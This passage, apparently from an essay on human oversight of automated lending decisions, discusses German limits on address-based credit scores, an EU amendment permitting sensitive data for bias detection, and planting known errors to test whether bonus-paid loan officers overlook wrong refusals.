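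Lawmakers can also restrict the machine directly, so that less depends on the overseer's motives. Under a German provision quoted in the SCHUFA judgment, lenders may not use a score calculated only from address data, and the person must be told in advance if the score uses such data at all. The bank's software could still give some weight to the district, and the German court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with the GDPR.

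The bank could check for discrimination itself. EU law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but the 2026 amendment allows organisations to process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, protect the information and delete it afterwards. But the amendment doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias. A bank that profits from biased refusals might prefer not to know about them, much as the dictators in the moral wiggle room experiments could leave the other person's payment hidden.

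A bank could test its overseers directly by planting known errors among their cases, such as 100 wrong refusals and 100 wrong approvals. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors *canaries* and treat a missed one as evidence of failing judgment, but an overseer may also miss an error on purpose. If officers caught 80 of the wrong approvals but only 30 of the wrong refusals, general tiredness would not explain the gap well. Wrong refusals might be harder to spot, so the bank should also give the same cases to officers who don't receive a bonus. If those officers caught 70 of the wrong refusals, the bonus would probably explain the difference.

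An institution could use such a test to justify its oversight in the way Green proposed. A regulator or another outside body would need to see the results, because a bank that profits from the missed refusals has little reason to publish them or change its bonuses.
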